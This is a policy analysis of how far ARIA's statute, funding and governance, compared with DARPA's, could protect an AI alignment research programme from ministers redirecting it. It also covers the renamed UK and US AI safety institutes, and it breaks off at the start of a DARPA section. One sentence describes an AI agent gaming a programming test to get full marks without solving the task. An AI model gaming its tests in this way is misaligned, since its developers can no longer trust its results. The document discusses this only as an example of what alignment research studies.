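# ARIA and DARPA as models for protecting long-term research, including AI alignment, from political change

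## What is an ARPA-style agency, and what would it protect an alignment programme from?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the US military. The Eisenhower administration founded it in 1958 under the name ARPA, a few months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that opened in January 2023 under a 2022 Act. Ministers modelled it on ARPA but gave it no single department to serve. Both agencies let a small number of technical experts decide, within wide limits, how to spend public money.

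An ARPA-style agency is a public research funder that gives expert managers on short contracts the power to design, fund and stop programmes. The UK government's policy statement accompanying the ARIA Bill, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (2021), lists American versions for energy (ARPA-E), homeland security (HSARPA) and intelligence (IARPA), along with Germany's SPRIND and Japan's Moonshot programme. The question here is whether this design could also protect publicly funded research on AI alignment (roughly, getting AI systems to do what people intend) when ministers change their minds or lose their seats.

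### How the design works

The policy statement uses an imaginary case to illustrate how ARIA would work. An industrial engineer applies with an idea for a flying personal transport device. Within weeks, ARIA pays her £50,000 to spend three months on a fuller proposal. If the proposal is good enough, ARIA employs her and gives her £20 million over five years. Her office director and the chief executive must both approve each of her decisions. She commissions research on light materials from Glasgow, Oxford and MIT, pays mixed teams of academics and companies to work on fuel, and hires consultants to study the transport market of 2050. She starts and stops projects as the evidence comes in. After five years, colleagues help her pass the intellectual property to companies, invest in firms that took part, or set up new ones.

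DARPA calls the person in this job a programme manager, and ARIA calls them a programme director. They serve a fixed term, which the British plan set at three to five years. The job is hands-on, and the UK government expected ARIA's directors to visit the teams they fund weekly or monthly. It also expected most programmes to miss their aims, and accepted this for the sake of the few that would succeed.

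ARIA is small. On 31 March 2026 it had 86 staff and 15 programmes, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). It had spent £152.3 million in the year, up from £30.7 million the year before, while Parliament had authorised £183.9 million. ARIA says the gap of about £32 million arose because it does not try to spend up to its limit, since it moves money during the year as projects do well or badly. That attitude is unusual in a public body, though some of the gap may reflect how hard it is for a young agency to forecast its spending.

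A research council, by contrast, sends each proposal to other specialists in the field for comment, and a panel then ranks the proposals. This process, called peer review, spreads the judgement over many people. It guards against one person's bad idea, but it also tends to favour work that most of the field already thinks is sound. In an ARPA-style agency, an odd proposal has to convince only two or three people. The 2021 statement let ARIA's leaders decide whether to use peer review.

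Britain's research councils sit under UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which had about £8 billion a year and supported some 54,000 researchers and innovators when ministers were planning ARIA. They considered putting ARIA inside UKRI, which had expertise and economies of scale, but decided against it because they wanted lighter rules on approvals and money than UKRI's governance allowed.

Neither the research councils nor ARIA is fully exposed to political control or fully protected from it. Peer reviewers, not ministers, assess proposals to the councils, but ministers do choose the subject of some of the money that passes through UKRI. The UK government gives the example of an £830 million fund spread over 34 themes that support government priorities. It promised that ministers would not set ARIA's research focus and that ARIA would choose its own programmes, though ministers kept a few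 legal powers, chiefly on national security.

DARPA has less room in one respect, since its programmes all tie in some way to the objectives of the Defense Department. That has not stopped it from producing things of wide use. The British statement credits it with a vital part in ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew, and with funding a forerunner of GPS and the first weather satellite. (This is a list of hits, drawn up by a government that was arguing for a copy.)

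Ministers gave ARIA distance from government so that it could act quickly. Normal government budgeting requires a project's cost, objectives and economic effects to be fixed or forecast well in advance, and the UK government argued that this suits research badly when nobody can predict the results. That argument did not concern future governments with other priorities, so any protection the design gives against political change is a by-product. Parts of the design could even make long-term research less secure, because a manager who can start an alignment project in a few weeks can stop one just as fast, and she will leave within five years.

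### Alignment, capability and two renamed institutes

Alignment research is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. For example, an AI agent taking a programming test might find a way to get full marks without solving the problem. Alignment researchers would try to work out why it does this, and how to train an agent that solves the problem even when cheating would earn full marks. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. ARIA funds some capability research. Its Scaling Compute programme has led to a £50 million Scaling Inference Lab, a testbed for new AI hardware, which ARIA says is meant to cut the cost of large AI systems quickly.

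Two events in 2025 prompted the worry behind this comparison, that governments could redirect alignment research. In February the British government turned its AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute, with an emphasis on national security and crime. In June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a role in America's technological competition with other countries. If ministers can make these changes by announcement, they could presumably also turn an alignment programme toward capability or industrial goals.

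Both institutes are best known for testing advanced models for dangerous abilities. Neither is an ARPA-style agency or purely an alignment programme, but they are useful here because each sits inside a government department and has little insulation. Insulation means legal, financial or organisational arrangements that make it harder for politicians to change what an agency does. It comes in degrees, and no public body has it completely.

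How much changed in London is debatable. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, said in one sentence of the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work "won't change" and that it would have a "renewed focus". The same press release announced a new team on criminal misuse, to work with the Home Office, and ruled out bias and freedom of speech as areas of focus. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's work on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. His examples did not include AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, the danger closest to alignment.

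The government did tell the Commons on the same day that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with this (statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025). Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, maintained that it had concentrated on security from the start. The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it also develops and tests mitigations. That mission is broad enough to include alignment research. The documents therefore fit a milder reading of the British change, in which ministers dropped some social questions, added crime and left alignment work roughly where it was, than the retreat from safety that critics see.

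The American change went further. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (3 June 2025) kept the testing of AI models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. But it also gave the testing centre the tasks of assessing the state of international AI competition, helping to secure US dominance of AI standards, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Those duties give the centre an interest in how American companies fare, whatever its scientists think.

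In 2026 the centre was renamed again. NIST, the standards institute that houses it, lists its tasks on a page titled with the new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. They match the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The likely cause of the renaming is an executive order of September 2026. According to Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, an article on a similar change at the Pentagon, the order tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Because a name can change while the tasks stay the same, finding out whether someone has turned an institute toward other goals requires comparing its tasks, and then what its staff do.

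### Five things to protect

"Protecting" an agency can mean protecting at least five things: its existence, funding, leadership, research agenda, or the use made of its results. In practice, some of these can be protected while others are not, and most of the examples so far come from the two institutes.

Whether an agency still exists is the easiest thing to check and perhaps the least informative. The US centre has survived two changes of name but has had great trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and fired him within days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026), and the head of NIST took over as acting director. In November the centre still had its $10 million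 a year but no permanent director.

An institute can also outlive the department above it. In July 2026 a new British prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which housed the AI Security Institute and sponsored ARIA. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and for getting the civil service to use AI, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Heloise Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, called the break-up a mistake. She argues mainly that splitting science, AI and digital government among three departments with wider briefs will make the work harder to coordinate and keep in focus. She adds that such reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds and that they create uncertainty for civil servants, businesses and research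 institutions.

An institute's funding can grow even after ministers have changed its agenda. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that by May 2026 the British institute had £360 million of government backing, against roughly $10 million that year for its American counterpart. In October the government promised it another £120 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* quotes the official reason, the need to withstand cyber, biological and "emerging AI-enabled threats". This growth could mean that the 2025 change did no harm, or equally that the Treasury pays for an agenda ministers like. Keeping the same leadership doesn't guarantee that the agenda will last either, since Hogarth was still the chair when the institute got its new emphasis.

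The use of results is the least visible of the five. An agency may run the studies it wants but have no say over who sees the results, who acts on them or what those people build with them. CAISI's list of tasks has barely changed since 2025, and it was still posting assessments in the summer of 2026, when it reviewed a Chinese model released in June. Then it stopped publishing its research. ABC News reported that in August members of Congress began asking why, but the article doesn't give a reason. The cause may have been a political decision or the loss of staff.

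The centre's findings also appear to go to the White House first now. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by the news site The Information, which cited a White House official, of a plan to move three of the centre's senior people there. The accounts are consistent, but both rest on unnamed sources. Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings to suit the technology industry. Others quoted by ABC News think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. They may be right, but the centre would still lose some independence.

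### Redirection and drift

The examples so far show redirection, in which someone outside the agency imposes a change in its research goals. Lutnick's announcement is a clear case. An agency can also drift from within, when its own staff or the nature of its results change its goals without an outside order.

ARIA's last financial year shows how an agency could begin to drift from alignment toward capability without any minister intervening. ARIA reworked parts of Safeguarded AI, its programme closest to alignment, to strengthen the "technical foundations and tooling" for later approaches. In the same year it doubled its investment in Scaling Compute, its programme on cheaper AI hardware. ARIA presents both changes as its own responses to what it had learned, and its chair, Matt Clifford, wrote that its revisions in AI kept pace with the technology while "staying true to their original intent".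 That may well be true. Two decisions in one year do not make a trend, and an ARPA-style agency is meant to be able to change its programmes.

It is sometimes hard to say whether a programme has been redirected or has drifted. It might change because people who move between government and an agency bring the government's hopes with them, or because the agency's staff guess what ministers want before anyone asks. Clifford, for example, used to advise the Prime Minister on AI opportunities, though nothing suggests that this shaped either decision.

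Redirection and drift need different remedies. Insulation protects against redirection by taking powers away from ministers, or by making those powers slower and more public to use. It does nothing to stop drift, and it can make drift harder to spot, because the rules that distance politicians may also distance other outsiders. ARIA, for instance, does not have to answer Freedom of Information requests. Ministers wanted to spare a small staff the work, but the exemption also means that a researcher who suspects an alignment programme has changed course cannot use such a request to find out why.

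## What can ministers still do to ARIA?

A minister who wants to redirect ARIA needs either its consent or a legal power over it. The UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*, which became law on 24 February 2022, gives those powers to "the Secretary of State", which in practice means the cabinet minister responsible for ARIA. That was the Technology Secretary until July 2026, when the technology department was broken up and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade took over science. The new department's science minister was to oversee UKRI, according to techUK's *Chris McDonald named Science Minister at newly formed DBIST*. The article doesn't mention ARIA, but responsibility for it probably moved to the same department.

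### What the Act leaves to ARIA

Section 2 allows ARIA to carry out scientific research, develop and exploit the results, and share what it learns, or to pay others to do these things. It can use grants, loans, prizes or investments in companies, and it can spend the money abroad. Section 3 allows ARIA to give particular weight to research that could bring large benefits but carries a high risk of failure. ARIA can cite this section if an MP or an auditor complains that a programme produced nothing. Alignment research needs this protection because nobody knows which approaches will work.

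Under Schedule 1, ARIA is legally separate from the state. It is not "the servant or agent of the Crown", and the Crown does not own its property. Ministers therefore can't simply tell ARIA's staff to change their work, as they could with the AI Security Institute in 2025.

But Parliament also left ARIA free to drop safety research. Section 2(6) requires ARIA to "have regard to" the desirability of benefiting the UK through economic growth, scientific innovation and invention, or a better quality of life. Safety is not on the list, and ARIA only has to consider the listed benefits, not achieve them.

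ARIA may lawfully fund an alignment programme, since one fits under innovation or quality of life, but it may also lawfully stop. Its directors could close the programme next year, put the money into cheaper AI hardware, and justify the change on grounds of economic growth, without any minister having to act. Adding safety to section 2(6) wouldn't prevent this, but it would oblige the directors to consider the loss to safety.

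### Money, orders, information and abolition

ARIA depends on grants from the Secretary of State. Under section 4 of the Act, the minister "may" make these grants, so has no statutory duty to give ARIA anything. The minister can also attach conditions to a grant, including repayment with interest.

Parliament also did not limit what the conditions can be about. BEIS, the business department then responsible for ARIA, expected routine conditions in its *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022). Its example is that officials would write to ARIA requiring it to follow the Treasury's rules on managing public money. According to the notes, any conditions on ARIA's grant also apply to the support it gives others. But the notes are not part of the Act and Parliament did not endorse them, so a later minister could try more ambitious conditions.

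Section 5 of the Act contains the only power to give ARIA orders about its work. The Secretary of State may direct ARIA on the exercise of its functions if the minister considers this "necessary or expedient in the interests of national security", and ARIA must comply. The minister decides whether this test is met, and "expedient" is a low bar. BEIS gives the example of an order to stop an activity or a partnership, but the Act's wording looks broader and would presumably also allow an order to start one.

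Under section 6, ARIA must hand over any information that the minister requests in connection with the minister's functions towards ARIA. ARIA can't refuse because it promised a researcher or company confidentiality, but it can refuse on grounds of data protection law or legal privilege. This power doesn't itself let the minister change a programme, but it does mean that ARIA can't protect an unpopular programme by keeping quiet about it.

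The Secretary of State can also abolish ARIA by regulations, without a new Act, but not until late February 2032, ten years after the 2022 Act passed. The minister must first consult ARIA, and both Houses of Parliament must approve a draft under section 10. The regulations could transfer ARIA's property, contracts and staff to the minister or to anyone else, so a programme could continue under a funder with different aims.

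The ten-year bar protects only ARIA's existence. A government could in principle comply with it while giving ARIA no money.

### Who chooses the leaders

ARIA's board has executive members, who run the agency, and non-executive members, who oversee them and must be in the majority. The Secretary of State appoints the chair and the other non-executives, except the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, who has a seat automatically.

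The minister may remove the non-executives (except the Chief Scientific Adviser) for long absence, for inability or unfitness to do the job, or on "such other grounds as the Secretary of State considers appropriate". The last ground is broad enough to include the other two, so although Clifford's term as chair runs to August 2030, he has little protection against a minister who wants someone else.

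Ministers have much less power over executives. The chair appoints them after consulting the other non-executives. Each appointment needs the minister's consent, but the minister may refuse it, or remove an executive, only on national-security grounds. A chief executive can serve two terms of up to five years each.

There is one apparent contradiction about this in ARIA's annual report for 2025–26. A passage on the make-up of the board includes the chief executive among the people whom the Secretary of State appoints. Eleven pages later, ARIA explains that the minister appointed only the first chief executive, and that the chair now proposes each new one. The second passage is right, because it matches the Act. The first looks like a drafting slip, and it also seems to count one executive too many. What happened in practice fits as well. Kwasi Kwarteng, then Business Secretary, appointed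 Ilan Gur as the first chief executive, according to the UK government's *Innovation heavyweights appointed to lead new Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, whereas ARIA itself announced Kathleen Fisher as the second. (That is weaker evidence than the Act, since whoever announces an appointment need not have made it.)

The word "only" may have been added late. BEIS's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill Explanatory Notes*, which accompanied the bill when it reached the Lords in June 2021, state that a minister may refuse consent "if" national security makes this necessary or expedient. They also describe a general power for ministers to amend other Acts as a consequence of this one. The final Act keeps that power only for regulations that dissolve ARIA. Both changes favour ARIA, although neither affects grants or directions.

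The minister must consent to the pay and terms of ARIA's executives and all its other staff, and Parliament did not limit refusals here to national security grounds. So a minister who cannot veto a programme director could in theory refuse the salary needed to hire her. In September 2022 the Chancellor made this less likely by letting ARIA exceed the Treasury's limits on senior pay for 24 posts, 20 of them for programme managers, scientists and heads of unit. That permission lasts ten years.

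### The framework document

The promise that ministers will stay out of ARIA's research choices is in the *ARIA Framework Agreement*, not in the Act. The technology department (DSIT) agreed the document with ARIA in 2023, and the Treasury approved it. Decisions on the portfolio of programmes are to be "set by ARIA, not ministers", and people with relevant technical expertise are to choose the projects.

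ARIA also has some practical freedoms. Its novel research does not count as "novel" spending, which needs the department's approval. It needed only one business case for the whole budget period that began with the 2020 spending review, but it's unclear whether this will apply to later periods. The department may review ARIA's performance before the first formal review in 2032 only if ARIA agrees.

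DSIT's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency framework agreement* (2023) is a promise between two public bodies. It "does not convey any legal powers or responsibilities", though both sides agree to keep to its terms. It is also easy to change. According to the agreement's web page, two months after publishing it the department added a sentence telling ARIA to have regard to how its projects contribute to Britain's climate targets. The addition was "without prejudice" to ARIA's freedoms, and the goal itself is fairly harmless, but it entered ARIA's governing arrangements without a vote in Parliament. The department could add a sentence about AI safety or industrial strategy in the same way.

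The two sides were due to update the document by January 2026. DSIT's page shows no revision after April 2023, and ARIA was still citing the 2023 version in July 2026. A new government department will probably want its own version, so there may soon be a chance to strengthen or weaken the promise.

ARIA faces a harder year in 2032, when the bar on dissolving it ends in February, the permission on senior pay expires in September, and the formal review is also due. A five-year alignment programme starting in 2029 would still be running when all three happen.

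### Turning an alignment programme toward cheaper computing

Suppose ARIA has an alignment programme with three years and £40 million left, and the Secretary of State would rather spend the money on making AI computing cheaper.

She would probably start by asking ARIA for what she wants, which is easy and leaves little record. She meets ARIA's chair at least twice a year under the framework, and her officials can take her concerns to the board and require "explanations and assurances that appropriate action has been taken". One of the department's directors general also sat in on three of the board's four meetings in 2025–26.

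ARIA can refuse, and Fisher has already resisted one kind of outside pressure in public. Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026) reports that when peers pressed ARIA over keeping science firms in Britain, she replied that this was "not only Aria's responsibility" and defended its American investment partnerships. But the Secretary of State, unlike those peers, controls ARIA's grant. If ARIA gave way to her in private, the best chance of finding out might be for someone to think of asking about it at a parliamentary hearing, like the one recorded in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025), where MPs questioned Clifford and Gur.

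If ARIA refused, the minister could attach a condition to next year's grant requiring ARIA to spend £40 million on cheaper computing. Section 4 seems to permit this. In British public law, a minister must use a power for the purposes for which Parliament gave it, but economic growth is one of the purposes in this Act, so the condition would have a decent chance of surviving a court challenge. It would break the promise in the framework, but ARIA might struggle to enforce that promise because the framework has no legal force.

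A minister could obstruct alignment research more subtly through the letter that sets ARIA's spending limits, which the department reviews every year. The minister could lower the limit above which ARIA needs approval, then delay approving spending on alignment. Cutting ARIA's overall grant would target alignment less precisely, because ARIA would choose which programmes to lose.

Neither the Act nor the framework requires anyone to publish the letters that contain these conditions. A minister who imposed them would probably still face a row, since ARIA controls its own announcements and its board members could protest or resign. If the minister is willing to accept that, the grant is probably the most effective way the Act offers to influence ARIA.

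A national-security direction would work faster, and ARIA would have to obey it. The minister would have to consider the change necessary or expedient for national security, which is easier to argue than it sounds. In December 2026 the government announced the first two contracts from a £180 million scheme for British AI companies. One company will help the armed forces run AI on the front line, and the other, Doubleword, will try to make the state's AI computing cheaper. In the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, linked the scheme to both national security and the economy. Once ministers describe cheap computing as a security need, a direction about it becomes easier to justify.

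A court could strike down a direction if security was only a pretext for industrial policy. But ARIA would have to sue the minister who funds it, and judges tend to defer to ministers on security.

Ministers could also use this route almost unnoticed. Neither section 5 nor DSIT's framework requires them to publish directions or report them to Parliament. ARIA must write an annual report on how it has exercised its functions, but the Act doesn't require it to list directions there. It also need not name funding recipients where doing so would be sensitive for national security. Freedom of information law covers DSIT but not ARIA, and it has exemptions for national security.

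Working through the board would take longer. The minister could replace the chair and several non-executives with people who cared more about industry. The new board could then change ARIA's plans, and the chief executive would normally have to follow its direction. If she objected that the change was a bad use of public money, the framework allows the Secretary of State to side with the board and direct her to go ahead. A new chair might also try to replace her. The Act does not specify who may dismiss an executive on ordinary grounds, but all the executives are employees on three months' notice.

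A purge like this would be obvious, and it would probably bring the minister some bad headlines and lead some good staff to leave ARIA. A minister could avoid most of this trouble by waiting and filling seats as they fall vacant, which looks like routine business. The resignation of one non-executive, Strive Masiyiwa, opened a seat in May 2026, and the terms of the rest (leaving aside the Chief Scientific Adviser) end between 2028 and 2030.

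Ministers cannot dissolve ARIA before 2032. After that, a minister could abolish the agency and transfer a programme's contracts to a body that would follow the minister's priorities. This would be an extremely drastic way to change one programme. It would also be public, because the minister would have to consult ARIA and win votes in both Houses.

The ten-year bar is ordinary legislation, so Parliament can repeal it, or change any other part of the 2022 Act, at any time by passing a new Act. It could give ministers a general power to direct ARIA's research, or put industrial goals ahead of everything else in section 2(6). This would take time. ARIA's own bill reached the Lords in June 2021, after passing the Commons, and took another eight months to become law. The minister would also have to explain to both Houses why she wanted to spend AI safety money on cheap computing. A government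 with a secure majority could do this, but would rarely find it worth the trouble for one programme.

The minister's easiest option is to leave ARIA alone and pay someone else to make computing cheaper. The contract with Doubleword shows that a government can do this without asking ARIA for anything. The alignment programme is then safe as long as there is money for both. If the Treasury later asked the minister for savings, she could take them from ARIA's grant, and the Act would give ARIA no legal ground to object.

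## What happened to ARIA when the government changed in 2024?

Labour won the general election of July 2024, eighteen months after ARIA opened. The Conservatives had created ARIA, and Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's former chief adviser, had championed it, which made it even less appealing to Labour. Labour kept the agency anyway, raised its planned budget and dropped the two main changes it had wanted in opposition.

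### What Labour asked for in 2021

Labour never opposed ARIA in principle. Ed Miliband, then the party's business spokesman, supported the bill at its second reading in March 2021, according to Hansard's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill* (2021), the official record of the debate. But he disagreed with ministers about who should set the agency's goals. He thought the government should give ARIA a clear mandate and then "get out of the way". He argued that DARPA had an obvious client in the defence department, and that the Japanese government had set seven goals for its Moonshot programme. He also thought elected politicians should choose the purposes on which an agency spends £800 million, though not the individual projects. He wanted the mandate to be climate change for at least the first five years, and by June he wanted ten years.

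Richard Fuller, a Conservative, replied that political missions confine research to a small part of what scientists could usefully explore. A mandate for AI safety would make an alignment programme harder to drop, but ARIA could hardly have started one under the mandate that Miliband proposed.

Labour's other main demand was that ARIA answer Freedom of Information requests. Miliband pointed out that DARPA, which has to answer them, had received only 47 in a year.

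The Conservatives had enough votes to ignore all this. According to the House of Commons record, MPs rejected two amendments by 364 to 263 on 7 June 2021 and then passed the bill. The Liberal Democrats also welcomed it, though they wanted a climate duty. Some support was grudging. Daniel Zeichner, a Labour MP, told the Commons he found it curious to pursue the scheme of "a now discredited former adviser" (Hansard, 2021). He would support ARIA if its money was new, but he feared it would compete with other research for the same budget.

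### What Labour did in office

Labour has not amended the 2022 Act to give ARIA a mission, and ARIA prepared its latest accounts on the assumption that its role and legislation will not change. The party openly reversed its position on ARIA's exemption from freedom of information law. In December 2021 its front bench in the Lords had voted for an amendment to remove the exemption, and Baroness Chapman had called the issue "a matter of principle". In July 2025 the peer who had tabled the amendment asked whether Labour would now act on it. The minister, evidently Patrick Vallance, said that the government had "no plans" to, according to Hansard's *ARIA* (2025). He repeated the Conservatives' argument about the burden on a small staff, and added that other countries had failed to copy ARPA because they kept everything on "too short a leash".

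ARIA's research on cooling the climate, which includes work on reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, was a harder test. The programme caused a public backlash, and the government does not favour using the technique. Even so, in May 2025 Feryal Clark, a technology minister, defended ARIA's freedom to choose its projects and supported its work in this area (Parallel Parliament, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, 2025). That September, an MP on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee suggested that the backlash had ended a project. ARIA corrected the claim, saying it had closed none of the programme's projects. Kanishka Narayan gave a similar defence in May 2026, calling the research "cautious" and "controlled" (Parallel Parliament, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, 2026).

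Clifford told the committee that this had been "a crucial test" and thanked the Technology Secretary for robustly defending ARIA. The episode is probably the best evidence so far that ministers take the promise in the framework document seriously. But the promise was also convenient for them, because they could tell angry constituents that ARIA had chosen the projects. It would no longer be convenient if ministers wanted ARIA's money for something of their own.

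The same government treated the AI Security Institute differently. Peter Kyle changed the institute's name and emphasis, and three months later his department was defending ARIA's right to choose its own research. This fits the idea that distance from ministers protects an agency, but doesn't prove it, because the institute tests AI models on the government's behalf, so ministers had more reason to steer it.

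### From £800 million to £1.22 billion

The Conservatives promised ARIA £800 million over five years. ARIA spent slowly at first, and only £16.5 million went on research in 2024–25. In September 2025 Chi Onwurah, who had led for Labour on the ARIA bill and now chaired the committee, asked Gur about a press report that almost £600 million would be left over. Gur replied that this was "exactly as expected". ARIA's first programme directors had arrived in August 2023 and had since committed roughly £400 million to programmes, to be paid out over three to five years.

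In the spending review of June 2025, the Treasury promised ARIA at least £1 billion over the four years to 2030, according to Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses*. The technology department's own plan, published that October, was more generous. DSIT (2025) set out these budgets, in millions of pounds:

| | 2025–26 | 2026–27 | 2027–28 | 2028–29 | 2029–30 |
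|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA | 184 | 220 | 300 | 300 | 400 |
| AI Security Institute | 66 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| UKRI | 8,811 | 9,220 | 9,589 | 9,791 | 9,986 |

ARIA's budget for the four years from 2026–27 totals £1.22 billion, an average of £305 million a year, compared with £160 million a year under the original promise. Its annual budget more than doubles over the period, while UKRI's grows by about 13% before adjusting for inflation. The AI Security Institute was to get just enough to maintain its operations, but ministers have since promised it more.

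DSIT called these figures "a guide" and said it would take money from programmes that underspent or did not deliver what it expected. ARIA doesn't try to spend up to its limit and expects many of its programmes to fail, so a department that applied those rules strictly could find reasons to cut ARIA's budget. DSIT also said it would look for chances to give ARIA more. The largest sum, £400 million, is due in 2029–30, and the next general election must take place by August 2029. A new government could therefore reduce that budget before ARIA had spent most of it.

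ARIA has so far avoided the savings the Treasury has sought elsewhere. In September 2025, Kit Malthouse, a Conservative MP, asked its leaders whether DSIT had told them to cut spending during the previous year's search for savings across government. Clifford said no, and Gur said he knew of no such request. Neither mentioned a formal exemption, or the 5% savings target from which ARIA is sometimes said to be exempt, so their evidence doesn't establish that ARIA has one.

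DSIT also kept ARIA's planned capital spending for 2025–26 at £183.7 million when it revised its plans later in the year. Over the same period, the department's total capital budget fell by £183 million and the Met Office's share fell by £80 million, though some of the changes may be accounting adjustments rather than cuts. But it was easy to be lenient with ARIA because it wasn't using all its money. The Treasury would have gained little by asking it for savings in 2024–25, when it was still spending so little.

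### One year's grant, several years' promises

ARIA usually plans its programmes to last three to five years, but Parliament authorises its spending one year at a time. Within the year, ARIA draws cash from the department as needed. Clifford told the committee that ARIA's single business case covers these withdrawals, so they don't need separate approval. Malthouse suggested that the Treasury hadn't used its leverage yet, and might one day start asking why ARIA needed £100 million that month. Clifford answered that officials had respected the spirit of ARIA's freedoms as well as the letter.

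On 31 March 2026, ARIA had research agreements worth £514.1 million in force. But when it explained in its accounts why it expected to remain solvent, the only future grant it could cite was the one for 2026–27. This is normal for a British public body and doesn't mean that ARIA is in trouble, but ARIA has promised researchers money that the government has so far only planned to provide.

The £514.1 million appears to be the full value of the agreements, including money that ARIA has already paid. ARIA spent about £145 million on research in the two years to March 2026, so it probably still had roughly £370 million to pay, well above its whole budget for 2026–27. If DSIT's plan holds, ARIA will have £520 million over two years, enough to pay this comfortably and start new work.

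Suppose instead that a government halved the £300 million planned for 2027–28. If staff and other running costs stayed at their 2025–26 level of about £24 million, ARIA would have £126 million left for research. If it had kept signing new agreements about as fast as it paid off old ones, it would still owe around £370 million, a third of which (£123 million) would fall due that year. ARIA could just about meet these commitments, but it could start almost nothing new. If the government cut the budget by three-quarters, ARIA would have to stop or delay more than half of the work due that year.

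Research teams would bear much of this risk. Suraj Bramhavar, who runs ARIA's Scaling Compute programme, moved to shut down two of his projects within six months, so ARIA's agreements evidently leave it some room to stop projects early. That flexibility helps ARIA manage a cut, but it does little to help an alignment group that has hired staff for four years. If the group signed its agreement in 2026, it would depend on three later budgets that Parliament hadn't voted on.

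The agreements do give ARIA some political protection. It supports more than 200 teams in universities, companies and other organisations, and a minister who stopped their work halfway would face protests. Letting existing projects finish but funding no new ones would provoke much less protest. An alignment programme could then end as planned with no successor, which is a serious problem in a field where the work is likely to need more than five years.

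### Who stayed in charge

Clifford became ARIA's chair under the Conservatives in 2022. Labour reappointed him in September 2025 for a term that runs to August 2030, after the latest possible date for the next election.

Gur's departure doesn't look political. He told the committee that ARIA's design limits the chief executive's term so that the agency keeps questioning its assumptions. The minister told the Lords that Gur's family had already moved back to the United States. Gur agreed to stay until ARIA had a successor in place. About 330 people applied, and Kathleen Fisher took over in February 2026. Pippy James, who had worked at ARIA since it began, became her deputy.

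Fisher came from DARPA, where she had led the office responsible for information technology. She specialises in cybersecurity and in formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that software does what it should. Safeguarded AI began as an attempt to get similar guarantees for AI systems, so ARIA's chief executive understands the programme's original idea unusually well. This is lucky for the programme but does not protect it from political change, and her successor may have other interests.

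Labour also filled three seats on the board in April 2025. Max Jaderberg is chief AI officer at Isomorphic Labs, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Nick McKeown has worked at Stanford and Intel, and Strive Masiyiwa, who has since resigned, is a telecoms entrepreneur. All three have links to the technology industry, as did some existing members, and there is no sign that ministers chose them to change ARIA's direction.

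### How hard a test was this?

The 2024 change of government was a fairly easy one for ARIA. Labour had supported the bill that created it. ARIA's budget to 2030 is only about 2% of what DSIT planned to spend on research, so ministers had little to gain from trying to close it. They would also have needed a new Act to do so, because of the ten-year bar on dissolving ARIA.

ARIA also had allies in the new government. Clifford had advised the Conservatives on AI, and he then wrote Labour's AI Opportunities Action Plan and advised the Prime Minister. Vallance had sat on ARIA's board before he became a minister, and as the outgoing chief scientific adviser he had urged politicians to "leave ARIA alone". It is hard to tell how much of Labour's restraint came from the Act and how much from these two men. If their influence mattered a lot, a government that didn't know or trust them might show less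 restraint.

The governing party has changed only once since ARIA opened. The agreement between the parties also dates from 2021, and a party that had no MPs then would have no record of supporting ARIA to be consistent with if it led a government.

Long-term commitments are also at risk when the same party stays in power. Greg Clark, the Conservative who chaired the science committee in 2021, warned the Commons during the bill's third reading that long-term institutions are hard to entrench. The Conservatives had been in power since David Cameron put the target for overseas aid into law, yet the government was missing it. Clark had set up an Industrial Strategy Council to provide some stability, and it was about to end.

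DSIT has been broken up, so different ministers will now decide whether to keep to the department's plan for ARIA's budget.

ARIA could also survive all of this and still lose its unusual willingness to take risks. Emily Darlington, a Labour MP, helped to set up the Technology Strategy Board, an earlier British funder whose founders had studied DARPA and which is now called Innovate UK. She told Clifford that the creation of ARIA felt almost like a failure, because the older body had been meant to take the same sort of risks and had grown cautious. Clifford answered that ARIA, unlike Innovate UK, has its own governing board and a legal mandate to take risks. Those advantages may well keep ARIA bold, but they don't give it any particular reason to keep funding alignment, since it could be just as bold in computing hardware or neuroscience.

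## How much freedom does a DARPA programme manager have?

A DARPA programme manager owes her freedom to the agency's director, and it doesn't protect either of them from the Pentagon or Congress.

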